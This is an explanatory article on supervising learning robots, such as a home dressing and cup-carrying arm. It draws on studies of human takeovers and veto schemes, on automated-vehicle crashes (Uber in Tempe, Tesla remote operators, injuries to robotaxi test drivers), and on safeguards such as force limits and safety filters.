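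A policy trained with HG-DAgger to copy every intervention in full did worse at both test tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly. *ROVE*'s method marks the point where the operator has adapted and begun to make real progress, then estimates which movements lead to success. Over three rounds of training, this raised the success rate from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Placing the mark at the start of the takeover instead, with other settings equal, lowered whiteboard success from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials out of 20.

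Neither task involved touching a person. A robot can safely pause above a toaster while the operator matches its pose, but a robot that pauses while pulling a sleeve up someone's arm may hold the cuff tight against a trapped thumb until the operator is ready. The awkward first seconds of the takeover would also happen with the person's arm inside the sleeve.

### Reading a push as a preference

A user within reach of the robot can correct it by pushing it, without any controls. The robot could give way and then return to its original plan, but a learning robot can also use the push as evidence of what the person wants.

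For example, suppose the home arm chooses the path with the lowest cost, where the cost is $\theta_h$ times the height of the cup plus $\theta_t$ times its tilt. The weights $\theta$ represent how much the user cares about each feature. A simple rule for updating them after a push is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,(\phi_{\text{pushed}} - \phi_{\text{planned}})$$

where $\phi$ stands for the height and tilt along a path and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. If the user pushes the cup 10 centimetres lower, the weight on height goes up and the arm will carry cups lower in future. But if her weak hand also tips the cup by five degrees, the weight on tilt goes down. She only wanted the cup within reach, and she has taught the arm to take less care to keep it level.

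Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy for such unintended lessons in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. Their software estimates which one feature a push was probably meant to change and updates only that feature. In a user study, people taught the robot better this way than when each push updated every feature, especially if several features needed correcting. In the cup example, this method would leave the weight on tilt unchanged as long as the software correctly picked height. If it picked tilt, the robot would wrongly change that weight and leave the one on height uncorrected.

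This remedy also assumes that the person pushed the arm on purpose. The grandson may bump it as he runs past, or the user may knock it when she coughs. The robot could ignore light contact, but a threshold high enough to exclude a bump from a running child might also exclude a deliberate push from a woman with weak hands.

### Dressing people who are distracted or overloaded

People also move differently beside a robot when they are distracted. Camilleri, Dogramadzi and Caleb-Solly (2022), in *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions*, measured this with a two-armed robot that helped each of 18 people into a jacket 30 times. The robot replayed recorded movements without learning or adapting, so participants had to time their own movements to match it.

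For the first ten dressings, participants had nothing else to do. During the next ten, they had to memorize four letters that appeared one after another on a screen, then say them in order. During the last ten, the researchers distracted them with a fire alarm and unexpected questions, neither of which the information sheet had mentioned.

| Condition | Failed dressings (of 180) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
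| Dressing only | 2 | 1% |
| Memorizing letters | 41 | 23% |
| Fire alarm and questions | 9 | 5% |

The failures were missed chances to get an arm into a sleeve, not injuries. The low figure for the alarm and questions may be misleading, because the paper's description suggests that each participant experienced only two distractions, or 36 altogether. The researchers attributed five failures to the alarm and four to the questions, so about one distraction in four led to a failed dressing.

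All participants completed the conditions in the same order, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the letters from the effects of practice or tiredness. But practice should have reduced failures in the second set of dressings, and tiredness alone would not explain why failures then fell in the third.

Recordings from motion-capture suits showed that, while memorizing letters, participants hurried to move the right arm and lost their timing with the robot. Those who missed the right sleeve then gave up on the left. When the alarm sounded, some moved away from the task. Some who were asked a question stopped cooperating and moved back to their starting position.

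Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as mental effort and time pressure, and gave the letter task the highest ratings. Only two people completed that task without a failed dressing. Those two also recalled more letters wrongly than anyone else, which suggests that they had prioritized the dressing over the letters.

A robot that learned from movements like these could draw the wrong conclusion. For example, if a person stepped away because of a fire alarm, the robot might infer that the jacket had come too close and start holding sleeves out of reach. Camilleri and colleagues propose measuring how well the person's movements match the robot's, so that the robot adapts only while the person is cooperating. This measure could also help keep distracted movements out of the training data.

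### When the user is the supervisor

If the woman at home uses the robot arm without a remote supervisor, she has to move her arms into the sleeves, judge whether the robot is working properly and correct it if it isn't. The people in the dressing study didn't have to supervise anything, but an unrelated memory task still made nearly a quarter of dressings fail. They were aged 18 to 34, and the robot wasn't learning. Watching the robot might interfere less than memorizing letters, because it is part of getting dressed, but it still takes attention.

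The user does have some advantages over a supervisor in an office. She can feel that the sleeve is too tight before a camera could show it, and she knows how she likes to be dressed. If her thumb hurts, she will pull it away without waiting for the robot's progress to stall. Pulling away is an excellent warning but a poor demonstration, because it may tighten the sleeve and doesn't show the robot how to free her thumb.

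A person's position can also prevent her from correcting the robot by hand. At one stage of the dressing experiment, the jacket restricted both of the participant's arms. Someone restricted this way cannot reach a stop button or push the robot aside, so she needs another way to stop it, such as speaking.

Illness or age can also make a user's corrections less reliable. A user with little feeling in one hand may not notice the snag, and one who has just taken a strong painkiller may notice it late. Someone exhausted may put up with a rough movement because objecting takes more effort. A child might push the arm for fun, or be too frightened to push it at all. If the software treats silence as approval, it would record the most false approval from the people least able to object, and their robots could get rougher with them over time.

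These are reasons for concern rather than experimental results. Camilleri and colleagues call for similar studies with people who have physical or cognitive impairments, including dementia, because these people are important potential users of dressing robots. Results from healthy young adults can't show how often such users would miss a hazard or how often the robot would misread their movements.

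### Actions that go ahead unless someone objects

A robot can reduce its supervisor's work by announcing its next action and carrying it out after a short delay unless the supervisor chooses another. *SPARC* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues) tested this with ten members of a robotics group. Each supervised a small humanoid robot that encouraged a second robot, standing in for a child with autism, to sort pictures of happy and sad faces. The supervisor had three seconds to replace each proposed action, such as giving praise or waiting.

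Each person supervised one robot that learned from their choices and one that made random suggestions. Those who began with the learning robot overrode 31% of its actions, then 68% of the random robot's. Those who began with the random robot overrode 50% of its actions, then 46% of the learning robot's. The stand-in child did about equally well with either robot, and supervisors tended to rate the workload as lighter with the learning one. They still had to read every proposal, and Senft and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not reduce the attention required.

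*Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compared the veto scheme with teaching by feedback in a larger experiment. Forty people, most of whom knew little about robots or machine learning, taught a virtual robot to bake a cake. With feedback, they could direct the robot's attention to objects and rate its actions afterwards. With the veto scheme, they had two seconds to replace each action before the robot carried it out.

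People taught the task better and faster with the veto scheme than with feedback, and the robot made fewer ruinous mistakes, such as putting a spoon in the oven. Average workload was 8.95 with the veto scheme and 12.9 with feedback for the first system people used, and 7.44 and 13.9 after they switched. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred the veto scheme. The veto scheme also gave people a wider choice of commands, so the chance to veto may not account for the whole difference.

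Both experiments used short sessions. In the cake experiment, people who began with the veto scheme taught for a median of about nine minutes in their first session and less after that. They had little time to lose concentration, which the scheme depends on heavily.

If the supervisor does nothing, the robot acts, and the software counts the silence as approval. In the cake experiment, an action that nobody corrected earned a reward of 0.25. If the person chose a different action, the chosen action earned 0.5 and the rejected one earned nothing. If the home arm used the same settings and its supervisor looked away for 20 seconds, up to ten actions could go ahead, each earning a reward. If one of them pulled the sleeve over the user's thumb, it would hurt her, and the arm would become more likely to propose the same pull next time.

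The opposite default is for the robot to wait until someone approves. A supervisor who looks away then causes a delay, which is much safer if waiting doesn't hurt anyone. But some actions can't wait. In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues give the example of a car that detects an obstacle and has no time to ask before braking, although braking for no reason is dangerous too. They suggest different forms of approval for different kinds of action. The home arm, for instance, could ask before pulling on clothing but loosen its hold without asking.

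Senft and colleagues also describe a study in which a woman used the veto scheme to teach a robot to support children during an educational game. She reported making a few errors. She could press a button to remove bad examples from the training data, but the robot couldn't apologize or otherwise make amends to a child, because the researchers had assumed that she would always act correctly. She also wrote that the robot often made good suggestions and that she needed to trust it more, and by the last sessions she had begun to. That trust may have been reasonable, but complacency is especially risky under a veto scheme, because unchecked actions go ahead by default.

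### Corrections that made robots better

Despite some errors, the same teacher trained the robot in 25 sessions, or about an hour and a half of teaching, to act alone with a similar mix of actions and a similar effect on the children. *LEADOR* (2021) describes work with the same scheme in which a robot taught by a specialist behaved better on its own than one following rules based on specialists' advice. It also reports that a teacher noticed the robot rarely started certain actions and began using them more often so that it would learn them. Supervisors can therefore improve their corrections during training as they learn what the robot lacks.

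People with little or no experience of robots can also help them learn. In *Teaching NICO How to Grasp* (Kerzel, Pekarek-Rosin and colleagues, 2020), 24 such people helped a child-sized humanoid learn to pick up objects by placing an object in its hand to start the process and retrieving it if the robot dropped it. Participants were more engaged when the robot itself asked for help than when an experimenter gave the instructions, and the robot's learning benefited. However, the help was physical, and participants didn't have to judge whether a movement was dangerous.

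The inefficient corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues measured were still useful once the software stopped treating them as ideal. Their method gives the robot a bonus for actions taken under human control, which encourages it to explore similar actions, while success at the task still determines what it finally learns. The method keeps two separate estimates of value because, with a single estimate, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that prompted the takeover and make them look valuable.

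The researchers used this method to teach a two-armed robot to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The robot succeeded in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30% for the best alternative method they had tested, and people controlled it for 10.7% of training instead of 23.8%. On a harder task, putting a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, the robot succeeded in half of 30 attempts with this method and in none with the alternative.

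The cake experiment provides more direct evidence on safety during training. One of the researchers taught the task five times with each system, following the best possible strategy. With feedback, the robot reached an average of 3.2 failures per session, because even an expert could not stop it from trying bad actions. With the veto scheme, it reached none. Several participants without that expertise also avoided every failure with the veto scheme, and more than half did so by their last session with it. However, the virtual kitchen stayed still for two seconds before every action while they decided, and a supervisor would not have that pause if a robot were already moving a cup towards someone's face.

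## Accidents and injury records from supervised robots and automated vehicles

The fullest accounts of supervisor error outside the laboratory come from automated cars. Like a learning robot, a test car runs partly learned software, and its developers expect it to fail sometimes and count on a person to catch the failures. There is also a public record of crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, cover crashes in which the automation was in use at the time or up to 30 seconds before, so a company has to report a crash even if a person took the wheel just before it.

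Comparing automated cars with a home robot arm is useful for studying attention and takeovers, but the two differ in when contact and stopping are safe. Any contact between a car and a person is an accident, whereas an arm that dresses someone has to touch them. The same pull on a sleeve can be normal or painful depending on where the person's thumb is. A car is also usually safe once it stops, unlike an arm that stops with someone's hand halfway through a cuff.

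Cars and home robot arms also learn differently. Uber's test operators marked unusual events on a tablet, and engineers used the recordings to develop the software. By contrast, a robot that retrains as it works can pick up its supervisor's bad habits, and crash records contain no information about that. The reporting order applies only to road vehicles, so it doesn't cover injuries from home robots, such as pinching.

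### A missed intervention in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs, its cameras and the operator's phone records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

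| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
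| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer round her, and suppresses braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

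Uber's software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed how it classified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It also didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators encountered them routinely.

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened without incident on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB describes such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

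An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. The woman was then about 74 metres away on a lit road, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding. Two seconds is barely enough, because people respond slowly to hazards they don't expect. But even late braking would have helped, by making the impact less severe or giving the woman time to get clear.

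The car could also have braked by itself. Volvo equips this model with a system that detects pedestrians, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does nothing. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements and a driver who never reacted. The system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

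Uber's own software severely restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking, the software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked for a false alarm or waited for her to act. If the strongest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and relied on the operator as the main protection against real hazards. Her presence therefore allowed the company to run a car with weaker emergency braking than the ordinary Volvo it was built from.

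### How much the operator's conduct explains

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. The evidence against her is strong. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and its three-week training programme included practice with motorized pedestrian dummies. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and investigators found no evidence that she was tired or impaired. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

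This explains why the operator missed the hazard, but not why a single missed hazard was enough to kill someone. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

About five months before the Tempe crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person used to sit in the passenger seat and take notes on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet that the operator could use, which freed staff to run more cars. The operator wasn't using the tablet when the car hit the woman, so the extra work probably mattered less than the missing crew member. A second person might have noticed the woman, and would very likely have noticed that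 a television show was playing.

Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Managers usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, so other operators probably broke the rule without being identified. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance a few months earlier. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager.

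One way to test the blame placed on the operator is to keep her behaviour the same and change something else. If Volvo's braking system had been switched on, the pedestrian would probably have survived. The technical obstacles to using both companies' systems could be overcome, since Uber changed its radar frequencies after the crash and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. Uber also simulated the crash with software from six months later, which recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result calls for more caution because Uber was testing its own product on a crash it already knew about.

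Replacing the operator might also have saved this woman, but it would have been a less reliable remedy. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. With that many trips, and at least 18 other operators known to use their phones, an operator was likely to be looking away when the software failed.

The operator's inattention did no more harm than leaving the same car unwatched would have, but an ordinary Volvo with an equally inattentive driver would probably have avoided hitting the woman. Koopman's warning that companies can put people in positions where a mistake is inevitable only partly fits this case, because the operator could have avoided watching television at the wheel. But some form of inattention was easy to predict, and Uber had done little to prepare for it.

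### Remote operators who crashed stationary cars

An intervention that ends in a collision is not always harmful. In one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists for Uber's test cars, the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car instead. This counts as a crash in the company's records, although the intervention may have prevented a much worse one.

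Three crashes of Tesla's robotaxis are easier to classify because in each, a remote operator took over a car that needed help and drove it into an obstacle. Tesla kept the details of the first two confidential until May 2026, when it released written descriptions of all 17 crashes it had reported by then. TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* quotes the descriptions of those two, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers the third.

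| Crash | Car before the takeover | What the remote operator did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Stationary at the side of a street | Drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph | Minor injury to the safety monitor in the car |
| Austin, January 2026 | Very probably stationary | Drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph | Scraped fender and tyre |
| Houston, May 2026 | Stationary on a dead-end road | Hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope at 2 mph | Minor damage to the car |

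According to the Houston filing, the car had stopped. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the car in the July crash had stopped at the side of the street and would not move forward, and that the injured monitor did not need to stay in hospital.

The January filing is less clear. In its account, the car was driving along a street when the monitor asked for help, and the takeover came "when the ADS was stopped". ADS stands for automated driving system, so this could mean that the car had stopped or only that the software had. The first reading is more likely, because Tesla's description of the July crash uses "ADS" for the car itself, in describing how the remote operator "turned" it to the left.

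If so, all three crashes were harmful interventions. A stationary car can still block traffic or get hit, but none of these cars was about to drive into a fence, a barricade or a stump before a person took control. The low speeds limited the damage.

The crashes also differ from a late takeover such as the one in Tempe. A remote operator who takes over a stationary car usually has time to study the camera views before moving it. Slow reactions are therefore unlikely to explain why the operators set off in the wrong direction, though they could have contributed once the cars were moving. Electrek cites general weaknesses of remote driving, including connection delay, a limited view and no physical feel for the vehicle. Those may explain why an operator would miss a tree stump in the grass, but the quoted filings do not establish the cause of any of the three crashes.

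The two Austin crashes happened even though each car had a safety monitor, who had requested help and, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, was behind the wheel. Someone who has just handed a problem to an expert may hesitate to overrule that expert a few seconds later. A care worker who called a remote supervisor to free a stuck sleeve could easily hesitate in the same way.

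The crashes show that stopping and calling for help is not enough for the home arm to recover safely. If the arm halts with a sleeve half on, the remote supervisor has to find out where the user's thumb is before moving anything. Moving slowly at first would also help, since the fence and barricade crashes happened at several times the speed of the Houston crash.

### Remote advice and wrong answers

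Waymo, which runs the largest competing robotaxi service, gives its remote staff less control. In a February 2026 letter to a US senator, quoted by Electrek, the company wrote that it had not used remote driving. Its staff answer questions and make suggestions, which the car's software can accept or reject. The letter describes one exception, in which specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used this function outside training.

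Having remote staff advise rather than steer limits the damage from clumsy steering, because the software still controls the car and keeps checking for obstacles. A remote adviser could not have driven one of these cars up a kerb directly. But advice can be wrong, and the software is least able to reject it on the questions that matter most. If the car requests help with whether a lane is closed, its sensors have not settled the matter, so the software may have little basis for rejecting a mistaken "no".

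The home arm could similarly stop pulling and ask its supervisor whether a lump in the sleeve is a fold of wool or a thumb. If it is a thumb, but the supervisor looks at a blurred picture and answers "wool", the arm pulls, and the supervisor has caused an injury without touching the controls. A log that recorded only who was driving would attribute that injury to the robot. To show the real cause, it would also need the question, the answer and the picture the supervisor saw.

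### Injuries to the people supervising

Supervisors can also get hurt. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries among people testing cars for Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. TechCrunch obtained the injury data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator. The cars braked or swerved suddenly, and the test drivers suffered whiplash, sprains and other injuries.

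Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported eleven of the injuries for 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Aggressive braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

Drivers at Zoox told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the cars sometimes braked for debris that wasn't there and sometimes braked after their software shut down. It also notes that the injury data are incomplete because the regulator requires employers to report only some injuries.

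Even an alert test driver can do little about a sudden stop, because the braking can injure them before they react. The driver's job is to protect other people from the car's mistakes, which exposes the driver to those mistakes all day. A care worker supervising a robot arm from beside the chair would be in a similar position if the arm mistook a shadow for a hand and jerked back.

These injuries also make it easier to understand why Uber suppressed emergency braking. The company was worried about false alarms, which do hurt people. But waiting a second before braking for a real pedestrian can kill that person, which is worse than the sprained neck a driver may get when the car brakes for phantom debris. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the delay and told NTSB that it had seen no increase in false emergency braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that finding may not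 apply at 45 mph.

### Remote supervision in homes

Companies have begun to send supervised humanoid robots into homes. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a San Francisco pilot, open to 1,000 households, in which Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a robot that vacuums, cleans kitchen counters and takes out the rubbish. 1X Technologies is also starting to roll out a humanoid called Neo.

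Tau's technicians supervise the robot's software remotely and step in when it gets stuck. They wear virtual-reality goggles that show the view from the two cameras in the robot's head. They also make many of the decisions, such as where to vacuum. The company trains its software on video the robots record while working in these homes. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that the company was still testing what the robot could do and was not sure of its limits.

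The technicians are also responsible for safety. According to Koch, they watch for people who get too close to the robot and can put it into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor and in effect shuts off. This seems sensible for a robot that could otherwise topple over, but it is a poor emergency stop when someone is standing next to it. Lying down takes time and moves a heavy machine through the space around its feet, where a small child might be sitting.

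Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look and can fall over. As it tries to get up, a fallen robot may thrash about and hit someone nearby. He also warned that a robot may reach out and pinch a person who tries to pick it up. He said nobody would want one anywhere near a child or a baby.

Remote supervision is weakest against these hazards. A technician has very little time to act when a robot falls. Afterwards, the robot's cameras may face the floor or the underside of a table, so the technician may not know whether it is safe to let the robot stand up. A person lifting the robot from behind could be out of view until the robot grips their hand. A camera elsewhere in the room would help, but it would also record more of the household's life.

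Goldberg was describing possible injuries. The CBS News report mentions no injured customers, but the service was only about a month old, so this is very weak evidence that it is safe. It is also a cleaning service, so its technicians can protect people by keeping them away from the robot. This doesn't work for a robot arm that passes cups and helps people dress, because the user has to be within its reach.

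Tau expects to phase out its technicians in about 2028 or 2029, once the robots are more self-sufficient. To know whether that is safe, the company will need to count the accidents its technicians cause or fail to prevent, as well as the accidents they prevent, which are the hardest to count.

### Successful interventions and missing denominators

Crash reports leave out interventions that went well, such as a remote operator guiding a car out of a dead end without hitting anything. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this would be true of any company's reports, however good its operators were.

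Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so their safety record can't be judged. Three crashes would be one in every ten takeovers if there were 30 in total, but one in every 10,000 if there were 30,000. The lower rate might be better than leaving stuck cars in the road. Nobody can estimate a reliable rate from a single crash in Houston either, even though Tesla had only three active cars there.

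Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, used that mileage to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. It found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, by roughly 65% according to Engadget. The result is encouraging for driverless cars with remote advisers, but it doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, is due to the advisers, because it covers the cars and advisers together.

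The raw reports also needed a lot of cleaning. IIHS researchers removed hundreds of redundant records and discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes for problems such as the automation not being engaged or no real crash having occurred, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. A simple count would also make driverless cars look worse than they are, because a light bump can break their expensive sensors, which makes their minor crashes more likely to exceed the cost at which a report is required.

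### Who writes the report

Other errors hide crashes or make them look less serious. Companies can report only the crashes they know about, and sometimes they find out late. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars but had not set up the system to send crash information.

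A car company can go a month without learning of a death involving one of its vehicles, so a robot company can easily miss a minor injury such as a bruise. The remote supervisor may not have seen the injury happen, and the user may not report it.

Companies also choose how to describe a crash. Tesla's account of the Houston crash begins with the automated system "being supported remotely" as the car rolled onto a grassy slope, and mentions the remote operator only in the next sentence. This leaves it unclear who steered the car onto the slope. In the same filing, Tesla listed the driver as remote for the first time in its 22 reports, although remote operators had also been driving in the two Austin crashes. In another report, Tesla described the car as having stopped but listed it as reversing in a data field. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have also confused fully automated systems with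 driver assistance on its forms.

Such choices can change who appears to be at fault. In March 2026, before Tesla released its crash descriptions, OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi AI System Involved in Multiple Low-Speed Crashes* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, blamed Tesla's automated driving system for hitting a fixed object at 9 mph. The entry appears to describe the January crash in which a person was driving remotely. It also stated that none of Tesla's crashes had caused an injury, although the monitor had been hurt the previous July. Anyone using the entry to compare human and machine errors would have counted a harmful human intervention as a software failure.

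The 30-second rule could leave a similar gap. As worded, it might not cover a crash if a remote operator had been driving for a full minute beforehand, because the automation would no longer have been in use. Crashes during long, difficult recoveries would then be the most likely to go unreported, although Tesla did report all three of its known cases.

The Tempe crash is much better documented because a woman died and a federal agency investigated. Investigators could compare the operator's account with camera recordings, the tablet's data and records of her video streaming. A sprained thumb in a private home would not normally prompt such an investigation. The only evidence would be what the robot company had chosen to record and what the user could remember.

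## Safeguards that do not depend on an alert supervisor

Volvo's braking system would probably have saved the woman in Tempe even if nobody was watching the road. Uber switched it off and relied on an operator instead, which reverses the order that machine designers normally follow. They first try to remove a hazard, then guard people against what remains of it, and rely on warnings, training and care only for the risks that guards can't address.

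The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists its requirements for industrial robots in the same order. Part 1 of ISO 10218, *Robotics* (2025), covers inherently safe design, then risk reduction measures, then information for use. Measures early in the list demand less of people. For example, a supervisor has to succeed every time to protect someone from hot tea, but a lukewarm drink can't scald anyone even if the robot arm and its supervisor both fail.

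For the snagged sleeve, removing the hazard could mean choosing a cardigan with cuffs too wide to trap a thumb. A guard could be a gripper that holds the wool loosely enough for a hard pull to free it. Watching the sleeve on camera is the last choice. A stop button is only as reliable as the person watching, because it does nothing until someone presses it, so it is not a guard even though it is hardware.

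Supervision is still useful for hazards that nobody foresaw. A designer can add a lid to prevent spills, but only a person is likely to notice that the user has gone pale and wants to stop.

### Limits on speed, force and reach

Simple physical limits work no matter what the policy has learned or where the supervisor is looking.

| Measure | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Gentler collisions and more time to react | A slow, steady pull on a trapped thumb |
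| Force limit | Hard pushes and pulls | Hot tea, and people whom a permitted force still hurts |
| Reach limit | Contact in forbidden areas, such as around the face | A person who leans out of the protected area |
| Separation monitoring | People who walk up to a moving arm | Tasks that require contact, and people the sensors can't see |
| Protective stop | Further movement after a sensor detects contact or a fault | Robots that are dangerous when they stop |

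Speed matters because a moving arm's kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. A 4-kilogram moving part carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second, but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. A motor can pull just as hard when it moves slowly, though, so the robot also needs a force limit to protect a trapped thumb.

The right force limit is hard to choose. Eder and colleagues point out that the force of a contact, its duration and the part of the body involved vary greatly between tasks and people. They suggest that a robot may need a calibration phase to fit it to its human partner. A woman with thin skin may need a much lower limit than her care worker.

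Separation monitoring stops or slows the robot when someone comes too near. In simplified form, the distance it has to keep is

$$d = v_p\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + b$$

where $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $t_r$ is the system's reaction time, $t_b$ is the braking time and $b$ is the distance the robot covers while braking. Suppose the grandson runs up at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves at 0.5, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake. The arm has to start stopping when he is about 77 centimetres away. This could protect him well, but the arm can't stay 77 centimetres from the woman it is dressing. Her protection has to come from limits on speed and force.

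A protective stop halts a robot automatically. It suits an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes can hold the arm still without power. A legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A safer stop would freeze the arms and keep the legs working, but that fails if the fault is in the balance system. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found research on control systems that cope with hardware failures and falls, but found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

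The home arm has a milder version of this problem. If its joints lock, they may hold the cuff tight around a thumb, but if they go limp, the arm may drop a cup into the user's lap. It therefore needs one kind of stop for dressing and another for carrying drinks.

### Software that overrides the policy

A safety filter is a program that sits between the policy and the motors. It lets an action through only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that would pass:

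$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \,\|a' - a_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v' \le \sqrt{2\beta d'}$$

For the cup, $v'$ is its speed towards the user's face after action $a'$, $d'$ is the remaining distance and $\beta$ is how sharply the arm can brake. If $\beta$ is 1 metre per second squared, the filter limits the cup to 0.63 metres per second at 20 centimetres from her face and 0.32 metres per second at 5 centimetres. Full braking from either speed stops the cup before it reaches her.

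This check doesn't depend on how the policy chose its action, so it still works after the robot loads a new version. Eder and colleagues discuss a similar approach, in which a monitor derived from formal safety requirements checks the robot as it runs. The monitor needs to check only what the robot is doing now, not everything it might ever do, which makes it attractive for machines that keep learning.

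A filter can also check the supervisor's commands. If the supervisor's hand is too far forward at takeover, the filter can stop the robot from lunging. Attention monitoring and help requests bring a person to the controls but don't limit what that person does.

However, the filter protects only against hazards it can measure. If it can't detect that a thumb is inside the sleeve, it can't block the pull to protect the thumb. It also needs a safe state to fall back on, and there may not be one when a robot is halfway through lifting someone from a chair.

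### Robots that ask for help

ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, gave robots two reasons to ask for help. The robot requests a takeover when

$$\text{novelty}(s) > \delta \quad \text{or} \quad \text{risk}(s) > \beta$$

Novelty is how much several copies of the policy disagree in situation $s$, and risk is a learned estimate of how likely the task is to fail. $\delta$ and $\beta$ are thresholds.

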